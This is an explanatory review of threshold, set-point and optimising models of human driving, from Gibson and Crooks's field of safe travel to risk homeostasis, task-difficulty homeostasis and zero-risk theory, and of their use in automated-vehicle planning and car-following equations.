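# Threshold models of human driving and their use in designing and testing automated vehicles

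## What drivers control, and three ways to model it

Models of driver behaviour try to explain how people choose their speed, their distance from other traffic and their position on the road. Traffic psychologists have proposed such models since the 1930s, mostly in the hope of preventing crashes. Engineers now also use them to program automated vehicles and to judge how well those vehicles drive. In several of the best-known models, drivers either keep risk or difficulty near a familiar level, or they pursue a modest goal, such as a comfortable cruising speed, and correct only when a safety margin gets too small. These models assume that drivers do not maximise anything. A rival family of models, from control engineering, assumes that drivers minimise a cost function.

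Traffic psychology has never settled on one of these. *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour* (Lewis-Evans, 2012) cites an analysis of more than 1,400 papers in the field from 1998 to 2008, only 15% of which used any recognisable theoretical framework. The reviewers whose work it summarises repeatedly complained that the models were too vague about their mechanisms to yield predictions an experiment could contradict. Part of the vagueness is about whether drivers try to maintain a target level or only avoid crossing a limit, which a control engineer would want to know first.

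### Driving as a self-paced task

Researchers call driving a self-paced task because the driver sets much of its difficulty while doing it. According to Lewis-Evans, the weather and the road are largely outside the driver's control, apart from the choice of route, but the driver mostly controls speed, trajectory and road position. A wet bend that is hard at 80 km/h is easy at 50 km/h, partly because the sideways force that the tyres must supply grows with the square of speed and so falls by about 60%. A tired driver can also make the task easier by dropping back from the car ahead, which gives more time to react.

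*Framework for operational design of experimental work in i-DREAMS* (Talbot, Pilkington-Cheney and colleagues, 2020), a report from a European project on driver monitoring, describes driving in terms of control theory. Drivers' own movement, relative to the road and other objects, creates the unstable environment they have to control. They compare what is happening with what they intended and act to keep the difference within acceptable limits.

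Self-pacing can also reduce the safety benefit of new devices. If a device makes driving easier, drivers can respond by going faster or following more closely, which traffic psychologists call behavioural adaptation. How much of the benefit they give up depends on the rule they use to set their pace.

### The field of safe travel

Gibson and Crooks (1938) made the first attempt at a general account of driving in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*. They proposed that a driver perceives a "field of safe travel", a region of open road ahead that bends with the lane and shrinks around obstacles. They defined it as "the field of possible paths which the car may take unimpeded" and wrote that it "exists objectively as the actual field within which the car can safely ...". *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (Shavit, 2026), a study of the geometry of parking, quotes that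 passage and points out that Gibson and Crooks took driving skill to consist of matching the perceived field to the real one. A driver who misjudges the field can feel safe when they are not, and any model in which people react to *perceived* danger has the same weakness.

The field contains a smaller region, the minimum stopping zone, whose length is the shortest distance in which the car can stop. The field-zone ratio is the depth of the field divided by this distance, and Shavit describes it as a braking margin. If a driver has 100 m of clear road and needs 50 m to stop, the ratio is 2. Gibson and Crooks thought that better brakes would not make driving any safer. If new brakes cut the stopping distance to 40 m, the driver would soon learn the new distance and, because "it is his field-zone ratio which remains constant", keep only 80 m of clear road.

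This is a target, because the driver corrects too much margin as well as too little. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Gibson and Crooks wrote that speed can rise until the stopping zone nears the size of the field and driving begins to feel dangerous. They linked this to the common-sense advice to always be able to stop within the clear road ahead. That is a limit, and the driver can have a ratio of 2 or 3 without reaching it. The two readings lead to different predictions about the brakes. A driver who only avoids the limit, and who already travels as fast as he wants, keeps the extra ten metres. The 1938 paper is thus a source of both the threshold idea and its main competitor within psychology, and Gibson and Crooks did not choose between them.

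The original study also offered little evidence. *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020) describes it as qualitative, the product of discussions between a psychologist and a student of driving. Kolekar and colleagues tried to measure a related quantity, the driver's risk field, which is how strongly a driver responds to an obstacle at each point in the area ahead. Eight people drove a simulator at a fixed 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a wide, empty, straight road, while low obstacles appeared one at a time at 77 positions. At 70 of those positions, the car would have missed the obstacle by at least 22 cm if the driver had kept straight. The researchers recorded how far each participant turned the wheel in the first second and asked for a numerical rating of how much steering seemed necessary. Every participant responded to obstacles that lay outside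 the car's width.

Drivers therefore seem to keep clear a space larger than the car, which a model that only computes a collision-free path would not capture. The experiment is less useful for choosing between a target and a limit, because it held speed fixed and tested only the dangerous side, where drivers would make a correction under either rule.

More recently, *The Field of Safe Motion* (Johnson, Engström and Victor), published by the automated-driving company Waymo, turned the old idea into a calculation. The model works out which positions a driver and the surrounding road users could physically reach, makes assumptions about what the others might foreseeably do, and checks whether the driver still has a collision-free way out. Because the result at any moment is yes or no, it is better suited to representing a limit than a target.

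### Good enough

The other source of the threshold idea is a 1955 paper by the economist Herbert Simon, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon saw no evidence that people facing a decision of any complexity rank every possible outcome, work with known or estimated probabilities and calculate which option has the highest value. He proposed a much cruder scale, on which an outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. For example, a person selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable. That boundary is the seller's aspiration level, and when offers come one after another, the seller takes the first that reaches it. A year later Simon named this behaviour satisficing, from "satisfy" and "suffice".

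Simon gave two reasons why a seller might treat offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, even though a rational seller would be expected to prefer the larger. The seller may have to answer the first offer before knowing whether the second will come. And where extra money brings less and less extra satisfaction, a two-step scale may be a fair approximation. Settling for a satisfactory option can also save a lot of effort. For two chess positions, Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves could unfold in about 10<sup>24</sup> legal ways, but that a player who stopped at a clearly good line could get by with examining fewer than a hundred.

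In Simon's paper, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. This is plausible psychology, but it would be awkward in a vehicle, because a desired speed that rises whenever the road allows soon stops limiting speed. Simon also showed, in an appendix, that a seller could set the acceptance price to maximise the expected sale price, so using a threshold is compatible with maximising. The calculation needs almost complete knowledge of future offers, and a seller without that knowledge starts with a high price and adjusts it with experience.

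A threshold model of driving needs both an aspiration level for progress, like Simon's standard for how much of a good thing is enough, and a safety margin for danger, like the limit in Gibson and Crooks on how little room is too little.

### Measuring the gap

Most experiments on following another car express the margin in seconds. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines time headway as the time the following car will take to reach the point where the lead car is now. In practice one divides the gap by the follower's own speed. At 25 m/s with a gap of 50 m,

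$$\text{time headway} = \frac{50\ \text{m}}{25\ \text{m/s}} = 2\ \text{s}.$$

Time to collision, which Hayward introduced in 1972, divides the same gap by the speed at which it is closing. If the lead car is doing 20 m/s,

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{50\ \text{m}}{(25-20)\ \text{m/s}} = 10\ \text{s}.$$

Headway and time to collision can give very different readings. A car 10 m behind another, both at 25 m/s, has a headway of 0.4 s, which is tailgating. Its time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing. The original formula for time to collision assumes that both vehicles hold their present speed. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) lists variants that relax this assumption, including one that assumes each vehicle keeps its present acceleration. If the lead car in this example brakes at 5 m/s² while the follower holds its speed,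 this variant gives 2 s as soon as braking begins, when the original formula still gives infinity.

Neither number is a rule of behaviour. Judging whether a situation is critical from time to collision requires a cut-off, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts as a weakness of the measure. In a threshold model, however, the cut-off is the central element.

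### Three rules for following a car

Suppose a driver is following another car and cannot overtake it. The lead car slows slightly and later speeds up slightly, so the gap shrinks and then grows. The follower's response depends on the control rule.

Under a set-point rule, the driver tries to keep a preferred gap to the car ahead, easing off when the gap shrinks and speeding up when it grows. Risk homeostasis and task-difficulty homeostasis apply the same rule to risk and difficulty instead of distance.

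A driver with a threshold rule has only a minimum acceptable gap. She brakes if the gap falls below it. Otherwise the size of the gap gives her no reason to act, and it may drift for minutes. The zero-risk theory of the Finnish psychologists Näätänen and Summala is the classic model of this type. A parked car satisfies every limit on following distance, so the model also needs an aspiration level, which is the speed the driver wants to travel at, say, 25 m/s. When the gap grows, she speeds up only if she is still below that speed.

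In an optimising model, the modeller assigns a weight to each thing the driver dislikes, such as lost time, closeness to the car ahead and hard use of the pedals. The driver then chooses the actions that minimise the weighted total over the next several seconds. The model needs no preferred or minimum gap, because the gap results from these choices. Giving lost time more weight, for example, shortens the gap. The driver makes any change that lowers the total, even when the situation is already comfortable.

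These rules are easier to distinguish in theory than in data. A driver who stays two seconds behind a truck might have a target of two seconds. She might also have a limit of two seconds and be in a hurry, so she drives right at it, or two seconds might be the gap at which her costs balance. The best way to tell the rules apart is to observe whether a driver closes a gap that is larger than it needs to be. Even then, a cost-minimising model can behave much like a threshold model if its cost is zero everywhere inside the limit and rises only beyond it. The shape of the cost therefore matters more than whether a model contains one.

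### How an automated vehicle chooses its motion

Most automated vehicles choose their motion in stages. Perception software uses signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners to locate the lane and to work out the positions and speeds of nearby road users. Prediction software estimates where each of them may go over the next several seconds. Many times a second, planning software generates candidate trajectories, discards those that are physically impossible or would hit something, and picks one of the rest. It usually does this by giving each candidate a score, called a cost, based on closeness to others, comfort and progress, and choosing the candidate with the lowest cost. Some newer systems merge the stages into a single neural network, which still has to learn which motions are better than others.

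Engineers use an altered form of Gibson and Crooks's field in motion planning. These risk fields, which *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) traces to Gibson and Crooks, assign a level of danger to every point around the vehicle. According to *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025), they are now common in perception and decision-making too. Many planners that use a related map, the potential field, look for the path of least cost through it, and Kolekar and colleagues remarked in 2020 that nobody had tested whether the result resembles human driving. A map of danger is compatible with any of the three rules, so a planner could instead accept every path on which the danger stays below a limit.

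Engineers can also produce the planner by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that usually takes place in simulation. They write a reward, a number that the simulated vehicle receives at each step, for example points for distance covered and a large deduction for a crash. A learning algorithm then adjusts the vehicle's policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, so as to raise the expected value of

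$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward for distance, written this way, has no point at which the vehicle has done well enough. Another metre gained always adds to the total, including a metre gained by pushing into a gap that a courteous driver would leave alone.

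The designer could stop awarding points once the vehicle reaches an aspiration level, such as a desired speed, and add a safety margin that triggers a correction when the vehicle crosses it. The vehicle might then drive less aggressively, since it would gain nothing from exceeding that level. It could still be unsafe, because it would also gain nothing from staying well clear of the margin and may spend the whole trip right beside it.

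## Models that hold risk or task difficulty at a target

In the best-known set-point model, psychologist Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory, drivers try to keep their risk of having an accident at a target level. Ray Fuller, another psychologist, later proposed a similar model in which drivers try to keep the difficulty of driving at a target level. Both theories predict that drivers who find a road safer or easier than they like will speed up, follow more closely or pay less attention.

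### Wilde's loop

In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) concluded that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the population's target level of risk. He borrowed "homeostasis" from biology, where it refers to processes such as keeping body temperature steady.

The loop begins when the driver sets a target level of risk. More by intuition than by calculation, the driver weighs the expected benefits of risky behaviour (such as arriving sooner), its expected drawbacks (a fine or a repair bill), the expected benefits of careful behaviour (a lower insurance premium) and its drawbacks (a slower trip). As Jackson (1991) explains in *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, target risk rises when the benefits of risky driving or the drawbacks of careful driving increase, and falls when the drawbacks of risky driving or the benefits of careful driving increase.

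The driver also perceives some level of accident risk and compares it with the target, a step labeled the "comparator" in diagrams of the theory. The driver becomes more cautious if perceived risk is above the target and less cautious if it is below. All road users' actions over a year or so produce a country's accident toll. After a delay, road users become aware of that toll, which changes the risk they perceive, and they adjust again.

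*Accident Models* (2011), an entry in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia on safety at work, compares this to a thermostat. A sluggish thermometer or a weak heater makes the temperature in a house swing more widely, but the average changes only when someone turns the dial. In the theory, better roads, better cars and more skilful drivers are like a better heater, and changing how much risk people will accept is like turning the dial. The entry therefore recommends rewarding people for accident-free driving. It makes an exception for people who always underestimate risk, who will take more of it than they meant to, just as a thermometer that always reads too low makes the house too warm.

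### A target that comes from maximising

Although the loop only tries to hit a target, the target itself is a maximum. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, it is the level of risk at which people think the overall utility, or net benefit, of their travel is greatest. If $B(r)$ is the benefit a driver expects from travelling at risk level $r$, and $C(r)$ is the expected cost, the target is

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \,[B(r) - C(r)].$$

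At $r^*$, taking slightly more risk would add as much loss as gain. Wilde's driver therefore chooses a target level of risk by maximising utility, then uses a set-point rule to stay at that level. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor warn in *Risk homeostasis theory* that evidence against this role of utility would leave the theory in "a state of conceptual ruins".

There is no clear reason for such a target to stay the same when cars get safer. Better brakes let a driver go faster at the same risk, which changes the curve $B(r)$. A driver who maximises would then recalculate $r^*$ and might get a different value. In Wilde's theory, however, $r^*$ would have to stay the same, because only changes in motivation, such as fines and bonuses, can move the target.

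### Full and partial compensation

The economist Sam Peltzman also assumed that drivers maximise utility, but his 1975 model makes a weaker prediction. As *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes it, drivers want both safety and "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and the freedom to be careless. A safety device makes a given intensity less risky, so drivers choose more of it. This might offset some or all of the safety benefit, and the model does not predict how much.

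Researchers call this risk compensation. Behavioural adaptation, strictly defined, also covers changes for the better. The loss of a safety benefit through riskier behaviour is also known as the Peltzman effect, largely because of Peltzman's analysis of US accident data from 1947 to 1972. He concluded that the safety devices that became mandatory in the 1960s had not affected the highway death rate and had shifted some of the harm from drivers to pedestrians. People have made the same argument about drugs that protect against HIV, and *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, says Peltzman's results have since been proven wrong.

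Vrolix found general agreement in the literature that road users adapt to at least some safety measures. Researchers still disagree about whether this adaptation cancels the benefit completely, as Wilde's theory requires in the long run. As early as 1949, Smeed, whom Jackson quotes, expected better roads to make people drive faster but saw no reason why the number of accidents should always return to exactly its previous level.

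Drivers can partly compensate for a safety measure without having a target level of risk. A driver who optimises will usually trade some of the extra safety for speed. A driver who follows a threshold rule will do the same if a safety limit had been keeping her below the speed she wanted. Only complete compensation, across many different safety measures, would be strong evidence that drivers hold risk at a set level.

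### One driver and a whole population

Wilde made two claims that can easily be confused. One is about a driver, who adjusts his behaviour until the risk he perceives matches the risk he accepts. The other is about a country, whose accident losses return to their old level after any safety measure that leaves people's motives alone. Jackson gives the formula that connects them:

$$A = R \times H \times N$$

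Here $A$ is the total accident loss in a period, $N$ is the number of people, $H$ is the average number of hours each person spends on the road, and $R$ is the population's average target risk, expressed as loss per person per hour on the road. The formula has no term for how well vehicles brake.

Applying Wilde's rule to a whole country rather than a single driver requires extra assumptions. *Do Safety Measures Really Work?* lists four: people have a simple idea of accident risk, they can detect every change in it, they can eventually compensate for it completely, and nobody can stop them from doing so. If drivers don't notice that a new crash barrier has made a road safer, they won't compensate, and accident losses will fall even though every driver is following Wilde's rule.

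People can also compensate without changing how they drive. Hoyes and colleagues point out that, under the theory, drivers can adjust their behaviour on the road, switch to another form of transport or stay at home. A motorcyclist who takes the train on a wet day reduces his risk without riding any more carefully. An experiment that measures only driving behaviour therefore tests just the first of these responses.

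The unit of measurement also matters, because the theory is about accidents per hour. If drivers start covering 60 km in an hour instead of 40, and their chance of an accident in that hour doesn't change, accidents per kilometre fall by a third while the theory's $R$ stays the same.

### Evidence from roads and taxis

Supporters of the theory often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. According to Vrolix, deaths and injuries per head fell sharply just after the switch, but accident rates returned to their earlier levels within a year. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports the same pattern for Iceland. Wilde argues that drivers overestimated the danger, took more care than they needed to, and relaxed once they learned that the roads were no more dangerous than before.

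The switch is useful evidence that perceived danger affects behaviour, since neither side of the road is inherently safer. But it does not show whether drivers keep risk at a target or only below a limit, because drivers who only avoided excessive risk would also have slowed down while the roads felt dangerous and gone back to normal afterwards.

Road improvements that make drivers feel safer are a better test. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that in New South Wales, cars went 3.2 km/h faster for every extra 30 cm of lane width, and trucks about 2 km/h faster. In Finland, researchers compared 548 km of randomly chosen road with new reflector posts to 586 km without them. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and the accident rate per kilometre did not fall. These results could mean that drivers keep to a target level of risk, or that they had been going more slowly than they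 wanted because they could not see far enough ahead.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports the best-known field experiment, which used taxis in Munich to test the prediction that anti-lock brakes would not reduce accidents. These brakes keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without them. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents and their drivers were more careless. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

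Random assignment rules out the possibility that careless drivers chose the better-equipped cars. The result is probably the strongest piece of evidence for Wilde's theory. But it concerns one device and one group of drivers, who presumably earn more if they finish trips sooner and so have an unusually good reason to use better brakes to save time.

A later study, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes among taxi drivers*, examined several behaviours in ordinary traffic. Drivers with anti-lock brakes kept significantly shorter time headways but did not drive faster, possibly because the traffic was too dense. They also wore seat belts less often, though other differences between the drivers or cars might explain this. The study concluded that people compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for those that reduce injuries. Under Wilde's theory,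 drivers should eventually compensate fully for both kinds, because both lower the expected loss.

*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* used one year of national data from Israel on three car safety systems. Cars with the systems had more speeding tickets overall. When the researchers used parking tickets as a sign of a general tendency to break rules, the association remained only for cars with parking tickets. If this reflects compensation, some drivers compensate and others hardly do, which is difficult to reconcile with a mechanism that all drivers are supposed to share.

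### Two simulator experiments

In a simulator, researchers can change the danger and keep everything else fixed. Hoyes and colleagues had 70 people, half aged 18 to 30 and half aged 45 to 60, complete two ten-minute drives. The cars ahead travelled at 20 to 30 mph in one drive and 30 to 40 mph in the other, while oncoming traffic kept the same speed. Passing a faster car takes longer, so the drive with faster cars ahead left a smaller margin for overtaking. The order of the drives varied between participants.

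People had significantly fewer collisions in the riskier drive, although they should have had more if they had overtaken as before. They pulled out less often when an oncoming car was in view and completed fewer overtakes. Hoyes and colleagues regarded this over-compensation as the clearest support for the theory so far.

Other measures moved in the opposite direction. In the riskier drive, participants drove faster on average and followed the car in front more closely. The researchers attributed the shorter gap to drivers getting stuck behind cars they could not pass. They also acknowledged that almost any short-term result would have been consistent with the theory, since it allows drivers to compensate too much or too little at first.

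The overtaking results also have a simpler explanation. A driver who requires a fixed minimum margin for overtaking will turn down more opportunities when the margins shrink. Drivers also have less reason to pass a car doing 35 mph than one doing 25 mph. Hoyes and colleagues argued that drivers in this simulator still want to overtake anything travelling at up to 40 mph, but this does not show that they are equally keen to do so at all lower speeds.

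Jackson tested the target more directly by changing the penalty for accidents. Twenty-four people each drove four ten-minute sessions in a simulator. They paid either 50 cents or two dollars for each accident, and a fine for breaking either a low or a high speed limit. Wilde's theory predicts more accidents when the accident penalty is smaller, and the same number under either speed limit, because a speed limit does not change how much risk people accept. Jackson found both. However, any model in which people respond to penalties predicts the first result, and with only 24 drivers the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the speed limit.

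### Evans's rejection and Wilde's reply

The safety researcher Leonard Evans made the most direct attack on the theory in *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data* (1986). He took the theory to mean that accidents per hour of driving stay about constant however safe the traffic system is. He compared this prediction with many kinds of accident data and found all of them incompatible with it. Road users responded to safety measures in many ways. They could cancel the benefit completely, but this was not particularly common. Evans concluded that the theory should be rejected.

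Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data and of Risk Homeostasis*, went through Evans's seven cases. He argued that the first was consistent with the theory and the second was wrong. He said that in the others Evans had ignored economic changes or the amount people drove, relied on guesswork, or used irrelevant or unrepresentative data. Wilde conceded that rebutting Evans's cases did not make the theory true. He asked for controlled field experiments, because archival data could be "debated ad infinitum".

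Long-run trends are harder for the theory to explain. In *Measures to improve traffic safety*, Evans (2004) reports that US traffic deaths per distance travelled fell by 94% between 1921 and 2002. In the printed debate *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless, 2002), the theory's opponents cite a fall of nearly two-thirds in US car-occupant deaths per distance from 1964 to 1990, and attribute 90% of it to changes in vehicles.

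These rates are per kilometre, whereas the theory concerns rates per hour. For deaths per hour to have stayed constant, average speeds would have had to rise about seventeenfold to produce the 94% fall per kilometre, and nearly triple to produce the fall from 1964 to 1990. In the theory's defence, the ILO Encyclopaedia reports that accidents per head of population have shown no downward trend over the century, after allowing for periods of high unemployment. But the theory's own formula gives the rate per head as $R \times H$, so if that rate stayed level while people spent more hours in cars, risk per hour must have fallen.

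Wilde could still reply that accident loss includes injuries and damage as well as deaths, so deaths can fall without a fall in $R$, or that the target itself can change. Wilde (1994), in *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, linked changes in the death rate per head in seven countries to economic ups and downs, which he thought had changed how much risk people would accept. He may be right, but people can also drive fewer hours in a recession, which would lower the rate per head even if the target risk stayed the same.

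These defenses protect the theory by making it hard to test. It can explain a return to the old accident level as drivers restoring their target risk, and any other result as a change in the target. Unless someone can measure the target separately, it is only another name for the accident rate, not an explanation of it. Adams thought the theory plausible but, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, called it untestable because nobody can measure target risk and no single index covers all accident losses. Lewis-Evans notes that the psychologist John Michon had also objected to the theory's circular explanations.

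Another objection is that accidents are too rare for a driver to monitor. Evans calculates that in the US in 2002, one driver died for every 172 million km of driving. At 25,000 km a year, a person would take about 7,000 years to drive that far. Someone whose risk doubles will almost certainly notice no difference in their own record, so they cannot use that record to hold their risk at a target. In Wilde's theory, drivers must therefore rely on other signs of danger, such as near misses or a feeling of going too fast, and these may change when accident risk does not.

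### Fuller's task-capability interface

Fuller avoided this problem by choosing a quantity that drivers can notice from moment to moment. Lewis-Evans recounts that Fuller first set out the task-capability interface, a description of driving, in 2000. It compares what the driver can do at a given moment, $C$, with what the road requires, $D$.

A driver's competence combines physical characteristics, such as reaction time and mental processing speed, with training and experience. Fatigue, alcohol, strong emotion or lack of effort reduce the competence available at a given moment, and capability is what remains. Demand depends on the road, the weather, the vehicle and other road users, as well as the driver's own speed and position.

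The driver is in control as long as capability $C$ exceeds demand $D$. As demand approaches capability, the task becomes more difficult and performance gets worse. When $D$ exceeds $C$, the driver loses control, and the result is a collision or, if other road users react in time, a lucky escape.

Fuller and Santos added task-difficulty homeostasis theory in 2002 to explain why people choose one speed over another, which the interface does not explain. In this theory, drivers have a preferred range of difficulty, which depends on how capable they think they are, how much effort they want to make and the goals of the trip. They continually compare perceived difficulty with this range and act when it falls outside. A driver slows down in a snowstorm because driving has become too hard, and may speed up on an empty, straight road because it has become too easy.

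### A range instead of a point

A driver with a target point corrects every deviation he notices. A driver with a target range corrects only at its edges. If $x$ is perceived difficulty and the preferred range runs from $L$ to $U$, the correction is

$$\begin{cases} U - x & \text{if } x > U \text{ (make the task easier)}\\ 0 & \text{if } L \le x \le U \\ L - x & \text{if } x < L \text{ (make the task harder)} \end{cases}$$

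Suppose a driver prefers demand to be between 40% and 60% of capability. If demand rises from 50% to 55%, she does nothing, while a driver with a target point of 50% would slow down. At 65% both would slow down, and at 30% both would try to make driving more demanding. When the lower limit $L$ equals the upper limit $U$, the range becomes a point. If $L$ is so low that demand never falls below it, only $U$ matters, and the driver behaves like one with a threshold rule.

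The lower edge therefore distinguishes Fuller's theory from a threshold model. It also makes the rule awkward to copy in a vehicle. A machine that reacts faster than a person has a higher $C$, so the same road is easier for it, and a lower edge would push it to drive faster or follow more closely until the difficulty was back in range.

A target range is more realistic than a single target value, since no driver corrects every small change in difficulty. But a range also makes the theory harder to refute. Lewis-Evans points out that nobody has established how wide the range is or how drivers set it, and Fuller suggested that it differs between types of driver. So whenever a driver doesn't react to a change in difficulty, one can say that the change was too small to take difficulty outside the range.

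In 2009, Broughton and colleagues predicted from task difficulty that motorcyclists would speed less in city traffic than car drivers do. They reasoned that motorcyclists should find it more difficult because they dislike braking and are hard for others to see. In questionnaires, motorcyclists did report less speeding in towns, but Lewis-Evans notes that speed measurements in the UK show that they speed about as often as car drivers in urban areas and are more likely to exceed the limit by a large amount.

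Papazikou, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the relationship between task complexity and driving risk*, used Fuller's ideas in an 18-week trial with 54 British drivers in their own cars, part of the European i-DREAMS project. In their statistical model, driving risk increased with task complexity, especially when they measured risk by headway. If drivers fully offset extra demand, risk should increase little or not at all. However, the study does not test this cleanly, because one of its most consistent indicators of complexity was the number of lane-departure warnings, which depends on how people drive as well as on the road.

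### From difficulty to felt risk

In Fuller's early theory, feelings of risk had a minor role, as a warning that task difficulty was near the top of the driver's preferred range. In 2008 he revised the theory and renamed it risk allostasis theory. (Allostasis means keeping a system stable by changing it, rather than by holding it the same, as in homeostasis.) In the new version, drivers continuously monitor how risky driving feels and use this to judge how difficult it is, so a preferred range of difficulty is practically the same as a preferred range of felt risk.

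Lewis-Evans gives two reasons for the change. One was an experiment by Fuller, McHugh and Pender, in which ratings of felt risk rose steadily with speed instead of appearing only above a certain speed. The other was neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily reactions can guide decisions before people become aware of them.

Damasio's hypothesis only weakly supports continuous monitoring because, as Lewis-Evans observes, it says that these reactions occur when a person meets particular stimuli, most of them learned. Research on mental workload raises a similar problem for the idea that drivers monitor difficulty. People can tell when they have too much or too little to do, but there seems to be no distinct feeling of having just the right amount. If so, drivers could detect the edges of a range of difficulty but could not aim for a point within it.

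Oliver Carsten objected in 2009 that risk allostasis theory was extremely similar to Wilde's theory and no more useful. Fuller replied that Wilde's drivers aim for an objective level of accident risk, which they choose by weighing costs and benefits. In Fuller's theory, objective accident risk plays no part, and drivers do not set their preferred level of felt risk by weighing costs and benefits.

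Fuller's theory avoids some of the objections to Wilde's. A driver can feel that a bend is difficult without knowing accident statistics, and the theory does not require a country's accident losses to stay constant. If a road becomes safer but drivers feel no different, they have no reason to compensate, and the safety benefit remains.

Carsten has a point about the structure of the theory, since both theories have a preferred level, a comparator and corrections in both directions. Another reviewer, Talib Rothengatter, welcomed Fuller's move away from accident risk but thought the comparator led to the same circular reasoning. It is also unclear how far Fuller has removed costs and benefits, because the preferred range depends on the goals of the trip. A driver who accepts more difficulty when she is late for a flight seems to be taking more risk to save time, whether or not she calculates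 the trade-off.

### Putting task difficulty into a car-following model

Engineers who simulate traffic need an equation that gives each car's acceleration, which Fuller did not supply. Kashifi (2025), in *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions*, adds a version of his theory to the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how one car follows another. The inputs are the driver's speed $v$, the gap to the car ahead $s$ and the difference in speed between the two cars. Kashifi measures difficulty by "task saturation", the ratio of demand to capability, and estimates it as

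$$\text{task saturation} = \frac{vT}{s},$$

where $T$ is the time headway the driver wants. Since $s/v$ is the actual headway, this is the desired headway divided by the actual one. Capability enters only indirectly, through the assumption that more capable drivers tend to want shorter headways.

At each moment, the model calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a \cdot \min\left[\,1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4,\;\; 1-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2,\;\; 1-\frac{1}{1-\delta}\left(\frac{vT}{s}\right)^{\gamma}\right]$$

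Here $a$ is the driver's maximum acceleration. The first term in the brackets brings the car up to the desired speed $v_0$. The second keeps it at a safe following distance $s^*$, which depends on speed and on how fast the gap is closing. Both were already in the version of the model that Kashifi started from. Kashifi added the third term, which slows the car when task saturation is too high for that driver. In this term, $\delta$ is the driver's sensitivity to risk, between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the driver reacts.

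For example, suppose a driver wants a 1.5-second headway and has $\delta = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 3$, close to the typical values in Kashifi's results. The third expression reaches zero when task saturation is about 0.74, which corresponds to a headway of about 2 seconds. At 25 m/s, he settles about 51 m behind the car ahead. Under the older part of the model alone, he would settle at 39.5 m, given a minimum gap of 2 m at standstill.

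Kashifi fitted the model to data from 32 people who drove in a simulator, once normally and once while talking on a handheld phone, and from 396 pairs of cars on a California freeway. The table shows the average error in the predicted gap, in metres, for drivers whose data he did not use to fit the model.

| Data | Model without task saturation | Kashifi's model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, normal driving | 3.63 | 2.63 |
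| Simulator, on the phone | 3.21 | 2.32 |
| Freeway | 5.32 | 4.81 |

The error fell by more than a quarter in the simulator and by about a tenth on the freeway. Some improvement is unsurprising because the new model has two more adjustable parameters. Kashifi acknowledges that it risks overfitting when the data are noisy or short.

The equation has no term for the phone call. Kashifi fitted the model separately to the normal and the distracted drives. Average desired headway rose from 1.29 seconds in the normal drives to 1.55 seconds in the distracted ones, while average risk sensitivity barely changed, from 0.59 to 0.60. The model can therefore describe how people drove while distracted, but it does not predict how a phone call would change their driving.

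The equation also lacks the lower edge of Fuller's range. Because the model always uses the lowest of the three accelerations, the new expression can reduce a driver's acceleration but never raise it above what the other two allow. On an empty road, he reaches his desired speed and stays there, however easy the driving is. In this respect the model has an upper limit on difficulty and an aspiration level for speed, as a threshold model does, although Kashifi presents it as an application of task-difficulty homeostasis.

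Individual drivers varied a good deal. When on the phone, Driver 8 left a larger gap, as Fuller would expect, but Driver 17 drove faster and left a smaller one. Kashifi classifies Driver 17 as a risk-taker, with a sensitivity of 0.51 compared with 0.63 for Driver 8. Driver 17 could also fit Fuller's theory if he accepted a wide enough range of difficulty, or if he did not notice how much harder the call had made his driving.

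## Safety margin models and the tests of whether drivers react only past a threshold

In Fuller's model, drivers always feel some difficulty or risk, and they use it to decide whether to speed up or slow down. In zero-risk theory, which Näätänen and Summala published in 1974, drivers feel no risk for most of a trip. They feel it only when they get too close to something, and then they try to get rid of the feeling.

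### Zero-risk theory

As Lewis-Evans summarises the theory, a driver may want to go faster because she is late or enjoys speed, but a mental mechanism, the subjective risk monitor, restrains her. The monitor is inactive as long as she keeps the safety margins she has learnt from experience. When she breaches one, it produces a feeling of risk, and she brakes or moves away until the feeling is gone, unless a strong motive makes her put up with it.

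The zero-risk model resembles a set-point model with a target of zero, but felt risk cannot fall below that target. In Wilde's model, drivers who feel safer than they like can take more risk to compensate. This never happens in the zero-risk model, so its drivers speed up on a clear road only because they want to get somewhere.

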